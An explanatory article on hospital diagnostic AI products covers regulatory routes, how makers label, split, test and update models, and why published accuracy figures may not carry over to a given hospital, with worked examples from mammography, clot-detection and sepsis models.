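# Diagnostic AI products in hospitals: how they are built, what they assume, and what clinicians need to know about them

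## What are diagnostic AI products, and how do they reach a hospital?

A diagnostic AI product is software that applies a trained model to a patient's data and reports a finding, a diagnosis or a risk to the patient's clinicians. The data may be a CT scan, a digitized tissue slide, an electrocardiogram, or the blood results and vital signs in the hospital record. The model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to many past cases. Hospitals get these products from companies, much as they get scanners. Most products reorder a worklist, mark a spot on an image or add a number to a chart, and leave the decision to a clinician.

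Two products for the same disease can behave differently in the same hospital because their makers trained them on data from different patients, defined the disease differently and set different score thresholds for raising an alert. Hospital staff rarely took part in those decisions.

### The main kinds of product

Triage software analyzes a scan soon after it leaves the scanner and moves suspicious cases up the radiologist's queue. It flags the whole case without drawing a box around the finding. One example is Aidoc CARE, which the consultancy IntuitionLabs includes among the landmark authorizations in its guide, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The range of such software has grown. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes triage for 14 conditions from a single CT scan. A scan without a flag still gets a full reading, only later,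 so a miss should delay the diagnosis rather than prevent it, as long as nobody takes the missing flag as reassurance.

Detection software marks suspected abnormalities on an image, a task regulators call CADe, for computer-aided detection. DeepHealth's Chest XRay does this for chest X-rays. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) announced its US clearance in September. Software that characterizes a lesion, for instance by scoring how likely it is to be cancer, is called CADx, and a product that does both is CADe/x. DeepHealth also sells a breast ultrasound tool that detects lesions, characterizes them and drafts the radiologist's report (Reuter, *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports*, 2026).

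Outside radiology, Paige Prostate Detect helps pathologists read digitized slides from prostate biopsies. IntuitionLabs says it was the first AI software authorized in the US for that job. Queen of Hearts, made by Powerful Medical, checks heart tracings for the pattern of a STEMI, the type of heart attack in which a coronary artery is usually completely blocked and treatment is urgent.

Risk scores inside the electronic health record combine data already in the chart, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, into a number that rises with the patient's risk. They need no images. Epic, whose record system held 42% of the US acute care market in 2024 according to TechTarget, trained several such models for its customers. One predicts sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to an infection. Another, the deterioration index, predicts death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive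 care. A third estimates the risk of readmission within 30 days.

### The authorization routes

In the United States, a company needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell most software that counts as a medical device. The FDA has three routes to authorization, and Europe has its own routes.

Nearly every AI device takes the 510(k) route. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must share an intended use, which is the maker's formal statement of what the product is for, which patients it is used on, and who uses it. Their technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker usually needs no new clinical trial (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).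 The FDA usually decides within 90 days of its own review time, but the total time is longer. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) gives a median of 170.5 days for traditional 510(k)s in that quarter.

510(k) review is a real check on these products. On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage products from 510(k) review under set conditions. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that one reason was the agency's experience with a single product code. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under that code, each time partly because of deficient performance testing or results. Many of those makers already had an earlier product of the same kind on the market. But showing that a product is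 equivalent to a predicate does not show that it benefits patients. Lunde (2026) reviewed 1,357 authorized AI devices and found 3 with an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

De Novo is the route for a new kind of device that carries low to moderate risk and has no predicate. The maker must show that the general rules for all devices, with or without special rules for the new type, give reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days. Innolitics found that the two De Novos of the second quarter of 2026, for neurological classification and burn wound assessment, took 328 and 485 days. Once the FDA grants a De Novo, the product can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions.

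Premarket approval is the strictest route and applies to the highest-risk devices. The maker must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, which often requires expensive trials. According to IntuitionLabs, the first AI device on the FDA's list was PAPNET, a system for rechecking Pap smears, which received premarket approval in 1995.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a device compiles a technical file and a clinical evaluation. For most diagnostic software, a notified body then audits the file and the maker's quality system. Notified bodies are certification organizations designated by national authorities, and no central EU agency clears individual devices. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the maker puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it across the Union and in some neighboring countries. The certificate covers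 a particular intended use, which can go well beyond assisting clinicians. Blake reports that the breast-screening company Vara obtained a CE certification in September 2026, valid in 32 European countries, for reports on normal exams that no radiologist directly reviews.

### How many there are

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. The list, last updated on 4 September 2026, has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June. Mesko counts 1,230 (76%) in radiology, followed by 154 in cardiovascular medicine and 76 in neurology. The 510(k) route accounts for 1,553 entries, De Novo for 40 and premarket approval for 21.

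Lunde's count of 1,357 ran to 5 December 2025, and not all of the difference is growth. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA sometimes adds older devices to the list, and the September version includes 1,433 decisions dated before the end of 2025. The agency finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it misses products whose summaries lack them. The list can also count a product more than once. Lee and Youn (2026) point out in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that each row is an authorization, so an updated version of an old product gets its own row if it needed a new submission. Some rows are for products that are not diagnostic, such as software for planning radiation therapy. The figure of 1,614 is therefore a fair measure of regulatory activity, but it is a poor guide to how many different diagnostic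 products a hospital could buy.

Lee and Youn put radiology's share of authorizations at 36% up to 2015, 86% in 2020–2022 and 78% in 2023–2025. "Radiology" here means the FDA panel responsible for the device, so the person who acts on its alert may be an emergency physician or a neurologist.

### Why many record-based scores never pass through device review

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January, sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

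1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from something like a heart monitor.
2. It works on medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, test results and history, or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

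Any product that reads scans, slides or heart tracings fails the first condition and remains a device. A score calculated from the patient's chart may meet it. The FDA treats a single potassium result in the record as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but it acknowledges a continuum between the two.

The FDA holds that software for a time-critical decision, including a hospital risk score, cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its basis. In the guidance's examples, a function that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test falls outside the FDA's enforcement, but the same function is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that detects sepsis from real-time data is probably also a device. A blog post, docnotes'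 *clinical decision support* (2026), drew that conclusion from the guidance issued on 6 January, and the version that replaced it on 29 January still treats time-critical software as a device.

Yet hospitals adopted sepsis scores on a large scale without FDA review. ACSH's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare* quotes the researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model in 2021. They wrote that hundreds of US hospitals had begun using such models, and attributed this to easy integration with the record system and loose federal regulation. Part of the reason is that a maker first decides for itself whether its software is a device, and if it decides the software is not, it submits nothing for the FDA to review. The FDA's guidance is also nonbinding. So a score missing from the FDA's list may lawfully fall outside the definition of a device, or nobody may have asked the agency whether it does.

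### From maker to bedside

DeepHealth's Chest XRay can serve as an example of the usual path. FDA reviewers decide whether to authorize the product. They see the test methods, the results and the comparison with the predicate, which is more than anyone else outside the company sees. The public gets a summary, and the FDA cautions that its published summaries leave out most of what an application may contain.

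Next, a hospital has to buy the product. It may buy directly from the maker, but many imaging products also reach hospitals through a platform, a company that connects once to the hospital's image archive and offers software from several makers over that connection. The head of radiology typically argues for the purchase, the IT department checks security, and someone in finance agrees to the price. Larger hospitals may add a committee for AI. These people normally have the maker's presentation, the public summary, and perhaps a published study or a short trial to go on, but not the training data or the full test results.

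The hospital's imaging IT staff and the maker's engineers install the product. They decide which X-rays go to the software and where its marks appear, and they check test images and error logs to see that the connection works. The product's accuracy on this hospital's patients has to be tested separately, and it can go unchecked unless someone arranges a local validation, in which the hospital tests the product on its own cases.

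When a radiologist opens an X-ray, the product either marks it or doesn't. The screen typically doesn't show whose X-rays the model learned from or how often its marks are wrong. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice a change in performance that mattered for safety. According to Carey, the FDA disagreed because the patient's true condition is often unknown when the image is read. For example, a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy.

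A score bundled with the hospital's record system reaches clinicians in fewer steps. The hospital already owns the system, so it may not have to make a separate purchase or compare products. A clinical informatics team, often under a chief medical information officer, decides whether to switch the score on and who receives the alert. The nurse or doctor on the ward sees a number or a colored warning.

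### The basic measures of performance

Suppose a hospital runs a product on 100 patients, 20 of whom have the disease according to a reference standard. The reference standard is the answer treated as correct, such as a biopsy result. The product gives each patient a score and flags everyone whose score is above a set value, called the operating threshold.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
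| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the product flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag (72 of 80, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (16 of 24, or 67%). Clinicians notice PPV most in practice, because the lower it is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. PPV falls when the disease is rarer.

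Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. The same product might then catch 18 of the 20 ill patients but also flag 20 of the 80 others, which raises sensitivity to 90% and lowers specificity to 75% and PPV to 47%.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random well one. The 20 ill and 80 well patients make 1,600 pairs of one ill and one well patient. With an AUROC of 0.90 and no tied scores, the ill patient scores higher in 1,440 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC is not tied to any one threshold, a ward cannot work out from a high AUROC alone how many alarms to expect or how many will be false.

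All these numbers depend on the patients they were measured on. Training data are the cases the model learned from, and a model nearly always does better on those than on new ones. Makers therefore hold back test data, which are cases the model has not seen, though these often come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training data. External data come from places that supplied no training data, and testing on them is called external validation. Of the three kinds of data, external data come closest to a buyer's situation, since most hospitals that buy a product had no part in training it.

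## How is a diagnostic AI product built?

Makers of diagnostic AI products usually pick a clinical task first. They then collect and label past cases, fit a model to some of them, test it on others, and release a fixed version that they later update. Buyers learn about some of the choices makers make along the way only if they ask.

MammoScreen, from the French company Therapixel, illustrates these steps well because summaries of several versions are public. It analyzes mammograms while the radiologist reads them, marks suspicious findings and scores each from 1 to 10. The FDA (2025) cleared version 4 on 3 July 2025 and published a summary written by Therapixel, as makers do for 510(k) submissions.

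### Choosing the task

The maker first decides what the software should find, and in which patients. A breast imaging product could look for cancers that a biopsy later confirms, or for anything a radiologist would want to examine further. A model trained for one of these targets will do worse on the other.

Buyers can normally find out what task a product is meant for, because its intended use is public, but the wording can be ambiguous. The FDA's form for MammoScreen 4 limits it to "screening mammograms", meaning routine checks of women without symptoms. Therapixel's own part of the document omits the word "screening" and describes the intended patients as all women undergoing mammography. A hospital that wants to use the product on women who have found a lump should ask which wording applies.

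### Obtaining cases and excluding some

Next, the maker gathers cases from hospitals, imaging companies or research collections. Where the cases come from affects where the product will work, as a later section explains. The maker then removes some cases, such as blurred images or patients without follow-up. This makes the data cleaner, but if the maker also removes such cases from the test data, the test becomes easier than daily work.

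Aidoc's tests of its software for flagging unexpected lung clots on CT scans show how much exclusions can vary. According to the FDA's summary of the version cleared in February 2025, Aidoc excluded scans with patient movement or severe metal artifacts when it tested the previous version. When it tested the new version, it excluded only scans that did not show enough of the body. The same sensitivity would be more impressive in the second test, because that test did not exclude scans with those problems.

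Therapixel describes MammoScreen's training data as "very large databases of biopsy-proven examples of breast cancer and normal tissue". It doesn't state the number of patients, which hospitals, countries and years the data came from, or what was excluded. DeepHealth gave more detail about a competing product, Saige-Dx, reporting in an August 2025 summary (FDA, 2025) that it was trained on 300,439 exams from 161,323 patients in ten datasets, mostly from the United States. But the summary for the next version (FDA, 2026) doesn't describe the training data at all, so buyers can't assume that a newer summary will be more complete.

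### Labelling, and settling disagreements

Each training case needs a label, which is the answer the model learns to give. The maker can take labels from biopsies, the original reports, or specialists who reread the cases, and the model will learn any consistent biases in those labels. When specialists disagree, the maker needs a rule for choosing the label, such as a majority vote or a senior reader's decision. Under a majority vote, a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Some makers may instead drop disputed cases, which leaves the easier ones.

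For the MammoScreen 4 test, Therapixel classified cases as cancer if a biopsy had proved it, as benign based on a biopsy or later imaging, and as negative based on later imaging alone. It doesn't state how long the follow-up lasted or who marked each cancer's location. It describes the training labels only as "biopsy-proven".

Not every label can come from a biopsy. Therapixel also sells a tool that grades breast density, and it used the majority view of five radiologists as the correct answer for each test case, according to a digest by Innolitics. Innolitics found no explanation of how the training cases were labeled.

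Buyers seldom learn how labelling was done. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) examined 98 triage, detection and diagnosis products cleared through October 2023. They searched the FDA summaries, the makers' product pages and related publications, but found no labelling instructions for any of them. For 56 products, they found no account of how the maker had defined the correct answer. For another 27, the makers referred to experts without giving their qualifications. Therapixel's summary is fairly informative by comparison.

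### Splitting the data, and how leakage happens

Besides the training and test data, developers set aside a tuning set, which they use to compare candidate models and settings. Many call it the "validation set", which a buyer could wrongly take to mean external validation.

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. The most obvious form is when the same image is in both the training set and the test set. A less obvious form is when different images of the same patient are split between the two sets. For example, a woman who attends screening every two years has several similar mammograms. If her 2019 exam is in the training set and her 2021 exam is in the test set, the model may get the second one right because it looks like the first.

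Suppose a product finds 80% of cancers in women who had no images in the training set, and all of them in women who had other images there. If the second group accounts for a fifth of the cancers in the test, the measured sensitivity is 84% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100%). At a hospital that supplied no training data, the sensitivity will be 80%.

It matters whether the maker separates training and test data by exam, by patient or by hospital. DeepHealth states that its plan for Saige-Dx ensured "no exam overlap" between the two sets, but that wording would still allow different exams of the same woman to appear in both. Aidoc's test cases differed from its training cases "in time or center", so some may have come from a hospital that supplied training data in another year. Therapixel has the strictest rule of the three. It uses each data source either for training and tuning or for testing, never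 both, so a woman could appear in both sets only if she had exams at two of the sources.

Reusing a test set can inflate results more slowly. DeepHealth's August 2025 test of Saige-Dx included cases from the test of an earlier version, and its 2026 test reused some again. DeepHealth did not train the model on these cases. But if a maker tests several candidate models on cases it has used before and releases the one that scores highest, that score partly reflects luck. Nothing in the summaries shows that DeepHealth did this, and Therapixel's rule would also permit it.

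### Training

During training, a computer runs each case through the model, compares the score with the label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The developers choose the model's design, how heavily to penalize a missed cancer compared with a false alarm, and when to stop. If they train for too long, the model starts to memorize the training cases and does worse on new ones. Some developers start from a general model built by another company.

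Developers also often train the model on a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, so that it has enough to learn from. This tends to raise scores, so a score can't be assumed to be a probability of cancer unless the maker has checked that it matches how often cancer occurs in patients with that score. Therapixel says that suspicion rises with the MammoScreen score, but its summary doesn't give a probability for any of the ten values.

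It names the technique (deep learning, with modules for calcifications and soft-tissue lesions) but gives few other details about training. This omission probably matters less to a buyer than the others, since few hospitals could predict performance from the training settings, and they would learn more from good test results.

### Choosing the operating threshold

The maker then decides which scores count as positive. Aidoc reports results for a default threshold and four alternatives. The table applies three of these five thresholds to 10,000 scans, of which 260 show a clot.

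| Aidoc threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clots missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 93.4% | 89.9% | 17 | 984 |
| Default | 91.7% | 91.4% | 22 | 838 |
| Most specific | 87.1% | 96.1% | 34 | 380 |

The most specific setting would miss 12 more clots than the default but raise 458 fewer false alarms. Which setting is better depends on who has to respond to the alarms.

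The figure of 260 is worked backwards from Aidoc's reported PPV of 22.2%, which fits a population in which about 2.6% of scans show a clot. Nearly half of Aidoc's test patients had a clot, and in such a group the PPV would be about 91%. Aidoc apparently recalculated the PPV for more realistic conditions, but it doesn't state next to the result what share of scans it assumed would show a clot.

A threshold also looks better than it is if the maker chooses it using the test cases. The maker of OsteoDetect, a fracture detector, avoided this by setting the threshold on a withheld part of its training data, according to the FDA decision reproduced by Innolitics. Aidoc explains how it chose the alternative thresholds, but not which cases it used.

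Therapixel reports sensitivity and specificity for MammoScreen 3, but not the score that separated positive from negative. For MammoScreen 4, it reports none of these. A radiologist who sees a score of 5 can't tell from these documents whether the test would have counted it as positive.

### Testing

Makers of image-reading products run two main kinds of test. In a standalone test, the software analyses labelled cases on its own. In a reader study, radiologists read the same cases with and without the software.

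Therapixel's standalone test of version 4 covered 1,475 women, each imaged on two Hologic machines. Version 4 reached an AUROC of 0.894 on images from one machine, the Envision, compared with 0.867 for version 2 on images from the other. Both the software and the machine changed, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone. The comparison also used version 2 rather than version 3, the predicate. Therapixel doesn't state how many of the women had cancer. It lists nine ways it divided the results, including by race, lesion type and data source, but doesn't give the results for any of them.

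The FDA (2024) summary of version 3 is much more detailed. Therapixel tested that version on 7,544 exams from three US centers and reported an overall sensitivity of 91.2% and specificity of 72.7%, with considerable differences between centers.

| Center | Exams with cancer | Exams without | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 1 | 75 | 2,616 | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| US 2 | 717 | 915 | 93.5% | 78.7% |
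| US 3 | 261 | 2,889 | 88.9% | 68.9% |

US 2 supplied 68% of the cancers, so the overall sensitivity mostly reflects results at that center. Cancer was present in 44% of its exams, a far higher share than in routine screening. At US 1 the share was under 3%, the most realistic of the three centers, and sensitivity was the lowest. US 1 had only 75 cancers, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 87%. Even so, 91% would be an optimistic estimate for a screening clinic.

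In the reader study of version 3, 23 radiologists read 240 mammograms. With the software, their average sensitivity rose from 70.6% to 79.3%, and their specificity from 81.5% to 83.6%. Therapixel mentions three such studies in the version 4 summary and says the software improved the radiologists' performance, but gives no numbers.

### Freezing the model, or retraining it in each hospital

After testing, a maker normally locks the model. Its internal numbers stop changing, so it doesn't learn from the cases it reads, and every customer runs the same version. Therapixel effectively describes a locked model in its summary, although it doesn't use the word "locked". The only changes it mentions are updates that it tests and announces beforehand.

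A maker can instead supply a training procedure and fit a separate model to each hospital's data. This suits scores based on patient records, because the hospital already stores the inputs and many of the outcomes. The model can adapt to local patients and coding practices, but it can also learn local mistakes.

Locked products and products that hospitals can adjust need different evidence. A study of a locked product at another hospital tested the same model that the buyer will run, provided the version is the same. The buyer's results may still differ because its patients, machines or staff differ, but it can at least ask about those differences. If a hospital changes only the threshold, the published AUROC still describes the model, but the published sensitivity and specificity no longer apply.

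A hospital that retrains a model on its own data ends up with a different model from the one a study tested elsewhere. The study is evidence that retraining can work, and results from many hospitals would show how often it does, but they would not give the accuracy of the new hospital's model. To measure that, the hospital has to hold back some of its own cases for a test, guard against leakage, and repeat the work after each retraining. The result at US 1 suggests that small hospitals will struggle to do this, since even 75 cancers left an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way.

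### Fitting the product to the hospital's systems

Installation can change performance even when the model stays the same. MammoScreen can compare a mammogram with an earlier one if the hospital's archive supplies it. In the version 3 test, specificity was 66.7% without an earlier exam and between 76% and 78% with one, depending on the type of earlier image. The groups did not contain exactly the same exams, so the earlier image may not explain the whole gap. But a hospital whose archive doesn't send earlier exams should expect more false marks. Therapixel publishes the combinations of images that version 3 accepts, but the hospital has to check whether its own archive delivers them.

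How quickly a product notifies its user also depends on the hospital's network connection. Aidoc measured an average of 40.2 seconds from fetching a scan to notifying the user, including the time to remove the patient's identity and upload the images to the cloud. This may take longer at a hospital with a slow network.

### Updates after clearance

In the United States, a maker needs a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller changes without one, as long as it reviews and documents them.

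A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission in advance for specified changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance reissued that August, recommends three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the maker departs from the plan in a way that significantly affects the product, it needs a new submission.

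Therapixel's plan for MammoScreen 4 allows the company to add support for mammograms from GE machines without retraining the model, and to retrain the model to support another manufacturer. In both cases, Therapixel must first show that the software does about as well on the new images as on images from Hologic machines. The test must rule out a drop in AUROC of more than 0.02 for most image types, and of more than 0.05 for one type. An authorized update can therefore leave the product slightly less accurate on a newly supported machine than on Hologic's.

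Therapixel promises to email users at least two weeks before an update. Users can opt out during that time, but the update goes ahead if nobody at the hospital reads the email.

DeepHealth has a broader plan for BAC, software that finds calcium in the arteries of the breast. Under the plan, the company may retrain the model to improve overall performance, to represent particular groups of patients better, or to correct drift (FDA, 2026). DeepHealth must lock each new model before release, and the model must meet the acceptance criteria used for the original clearance. DeepHealth will report changes and performance results to users in the instructions for use. The FDA summary doesn't mention advance notice or a way to opt out, so a hospital may have to reread the instructions to learn that the model has changed.

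MammoScreen's next clearance shows how hard it can be for outsiders to follow these changes. According to the FDA (2026) summary of version 5, the algorithm is the same as in version 4, and Therapixel sought clearance for additional views and combinations of images. The supported equipment now includes GE machines, but Therapixel reports no test comparing GE images with Hologic ones. It may have added GE earlier under its plan, though it doesn't say so.

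In the same summary, Therapixel states that version 5 passed if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in performance was above zero, but several of the lower ends it reports are below zero. The wording of the criterion is probably a mistake, because the stated aim was to show that performance was no worse, and such tests usually tolerate a small loss. Readers still can't tell how large a loss Therapixel would have accepted.

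Hospitals can look up whether a product has a plan, because the FDA (2026) database entry for each clearance has a field for it. For MammoScreen 5, the field is marked "No". It covers only that clearance, so it doesn't show which changes Therapixel made under the plan for version 4.

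## What does a product assume about the disease, the patients and the ward?

When a maker picks a label, a set of test cases and a threshold, it also makes assumptions about the hospitals where the product will run. Published results carry over to a hospital only if five things are true there:

1. The label stands for the disease that clinicians want to find.
2. The disease is about as common as it was in the test.
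3. Staff and machines record the inputs in the same way.
4. The harm of a miss, relative to a false alarm, is what the threshold implies.
5. Someone can act on the flag in time.

### The label stands for the disease

There is no single test for sepsis that settles the diagnosis the way a biopsy usually does for a lump that might be cancer. Hospitals and researchers instead apply rules to the patient's record, and different rules identify different patients as having sepsis.

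Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition of sepsis matters for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. Epic designs the model, and each customer trains it on its own records. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, trained it on about 250,000 patient encounters from early 2023. From 17 March to 31 August 2024, the model gave every adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores. The researchers compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis.

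Sepsis-3 is the usual definition in research and the one the model learned from. SEP-1, the basis for US hospitals' quality reporting, requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, plus organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

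| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The PPVs and warning times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity, apparently chosen separately for each definition. The patients and the model are the same in all three columns, yet more than twice as many patients have sepsis under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1. Someone could accurately report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for this model, depending on the definition. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but not the highest PPV, partly because fewer patients meet it.

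Two of these definitions depend on what clinicians did. If nobody suspects an infection, nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, and the record may show no sepsis. A model trained on such labels may partly learn which patients clinicians already suspect.

A convenient label can also be consistently too high or too low for one group of patients. The best-known case is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and coordinated care. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the maker had trained the model to predict medical spending. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

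Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The model didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attributed to barriers to care, among other causes. Replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the gap in chronic conditions closed, would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

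Testing the model against the maker's chosen label, cost, would not have revealed the problem, because the model predicted cost accurately. Obermeyer's team then trained new models on the hospital's data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Doctors could see more of the patient's record but corrected little of the problem. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random choice among patients with similar scores.

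Cost was an understandable choice of label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it summarizes health needs efficiently, is available in many datasets, and needs no cleaning.

Frequent use of health care can also distort a model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with stroke, but they identify people who see doctors often. Their strokes may also be more likely to be recorded.

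### The disease is as common as in the test

Suppose a product has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The table shows what happens when a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients.

| | Half are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 20 |
| True flags | 450 | 18 |
| Patients without the disease | 500 | 980 |
| False flags | 50 | 98 |
| PPV | 90% | 16% |

The product is equally good at its task in both columns. In the second, it simply has many more well patients in whom to make mistakes. The general formula is

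PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease.

The first column is close to how makers often test. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) write in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, that studies submitted for approval usually have a prevalence of about 50%, mainly because a lower prevalence would require a much larger study. Their example is a product, authorized in Europe and the US, that finds unexpected lung clots with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 3% of scans show a clot, 63% of the scans it flags have no clot.

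Klontzas and colleagues conclude that these figures would have made it clear in advance that a hospital shouldn't deploy the product. That seems too strong. Per 1,000 scans, the product would raise about 28 true flags and 49 false ones. It may still be worth using if a radiologist can dismiss a false flag in a minute, since it would find clots that could otherwise go unnoticed. It may not be worth using if, as they fear, false flags lead to more scans and unnecessary anticoagulants.

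The kinds of patients, as well as the prevalence, change between a test and a ward. Sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence as long as the ill and well patients are of the same kind. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 374 of those 135,163 visits met Sepsis-3. Many of these patients are easy to score as low risk. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants the score for its inpatients.

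### The inputs are recorded in the same way

The numbers or pixels a model receives can change even when the patient hasn't. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Hologic makes both machines, so a compatibility list that names only manufacturers wouldn't distinguish between them.

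The team then ran the system silently at 12 screening sites in London, starting in late 2023, with thresholds based on images mostly from 2016. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the team reset the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Newer scanners were probably only part of the cause, since Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the mix of patients.

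The AUROC, measured in the same way, was 0.98 for both the old and the new images. The system still ranked the women well, but the original threshold was wrong for the new images, and a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed this.

Machine settings can also affect how images are read. A team led by William Lotter studied seven of them, including X-ray voltage, compression force and paddle size, and found effects on both AI and radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. Some products try to remove such differences before the analysis. According to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, version 1.5 of Transpara, a breast-imaging product from ScreenPoint Medical, adjusts image intensity to reduce variation between scanner makers.

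Record-based scores similarly depend on how staff fill in the chart. To install Epic's model, the Mass General Brigham team had to match each input to a field in its own records. If the field for oxygen delivery was empty, the model treated the patient as breathing room air. That default is sensible if nurses reliably record oxygen in that field, but if they type it into a free-text note instead, the model would treat a patient who needs oxygen as healthier than they are.

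### A miss and a false alarm are as harmful as the threshold implies

Every threshold implies an assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody at the company discussed it. A few lines of algebra connect the threshold to that assumption.

Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. Let C_FP be the harm of a false alarm and C_FN the harm of a miss. If the product flags the patient, harm arises only if the patient is well, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it stays silent, harm arises only if the patient is ill, and the expected harm is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

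p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP.

Solving for p gives the threshold, p*, above which the product should raise a flag:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, p* is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If the two are equally harmful, p* is 50%.

C_FN, the harm assigned to a missed case, must count only the extra harm that the miss causes, because patients whose disease is found in time may also suffer. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancer. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues assume that 95 in 100 women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15 in 100 women whose cancer is found, so the extra harm is 80 in 100. Unnecessary surgery seriously harms 5 in 100. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

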